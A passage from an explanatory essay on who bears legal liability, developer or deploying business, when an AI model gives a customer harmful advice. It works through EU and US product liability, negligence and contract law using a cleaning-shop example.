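| Negligence law in EU countries and US states | Probably liable | Possibly liable, though the warning helps its defence |
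| California and Texas AI laws | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |

The AI Act does little for the customer. A cleaning shop's assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so no article requires the filter. Article 55 concerns risks on the scale of the whole EU market. Even if one of the companies had broken the Act, the fine would go to public funds, not to the customer.

Product liability and negligence law govern compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The customer would have to prove that a defective product caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The developer of a defective component can be liable alongside the company that built it into a product, and the shop's failure to add a filter would not by itself reduce what the developer owes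 the customer. But the directive does not count information as a product, so a court would have to decide whether the assistant's answer was a fault in the software or just bad information, like a mistake in a book. It would also have to decide whether the underlying model was defective, given that the developer supplied it with a warning about this very problem.

Negligence is the clearest claim against the shop, because it knew of the danger, could have installed the filter, and chose not to. After the warning, it can no longer use what would have been its best defence, that a small business could not have foreseen such an answer. It might still argue that the filter would not have caught this question, or that the customer ignored the label on the bottle. If the shop loses, it will have to pay for more of the harm it causes, and in the earlier invented example that change made the filter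 worth buying.

The same warning can help or hurt the developer. It shows that the developer took some care, and US courts sometimes let the supplier of a component or bulk material rely on the buyer to protect the final user. The courts consider how dangerous the product is, how reliable the buyer seems, and how easily the supplier could have protected people itself. A chemical company can reasonably expect an experienced manufacturer to read a safety sheet, but a small shop with no AI specialist is a less reliable buyer. The email also proves that the developer knew about the fault. The customer's lawyer would ask why the developer didn't switch the filter on by default, since the requests were passing through its own servers.

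If the shop had downloaded the model, the developer could not have switched on any safeguards itself. The developer would have a better defence on that point, but the customer could argue that it should have trained the model to answer correctly or not released it in that state. Courts have no settled rule for how much the release channel should matter.

The contract may also determine who finally pays. Williams and colleagues point out that terms of service can make one company cover the other's losses. A developer might have the shop promise to pay any claim arising from the assistant. Such a promise normally binds only the two companies, so the customer can still sue the developer, who may end up paying if the shop goes bankrupt.

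Responsibility is clearer if the assistant reveals another customer's address. EU data protection law makes the shop primarily responsible for keeping its customers' data safe, because the shop decides how to use that data.

### The case for each side

There is a strong practical argument for putting the duties on developers. Developers know the model's weaknesses, employ specialists, and can fix a fault for thousands of customers at once. A regulator can supervise a few dozen developers more easily than hundreds of thousands of deployers. If the law made every shop assess the model it uses, most would probably buy the same template from a consultant, and the paperwork might not make customers any safer.

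Their opponents reply that deployers understand their own fields better than the developer does, whether they deal with bleach, loans or children. The cleaning shop knows what it sells and who asks about it. The developer can't foresee every product that others will build, and a law that held it responsible for all of them would encourage it to monitor its customers closely or refuse the riskier ones. Small developers might also stop publishing their models. A duty on deployers gives the company that profits from the product a reason to learn how it behaves.

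Each argument is right about some safeguards. The developer is better placed to test whether a model gives dangerous chemical advice and to supply a filter that catches it, while the shop is better placed to decide that its assistant should answer such questions only by quoting the product's label. EU law already follows this division to some extent, since it requires developers to explain their models and requires companies that use AI for hiring or credit to oversee it.

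The division of responsibility between developer and deployer works least well when a small company downloads a model. Shifting the duty from one to the other doesn't give the developer control over the downloaded copy or the company more expertise. Legislators could instead give part of the duty to a host or a model-sharing site, which Williams and colleagues list among the questions that still need research.
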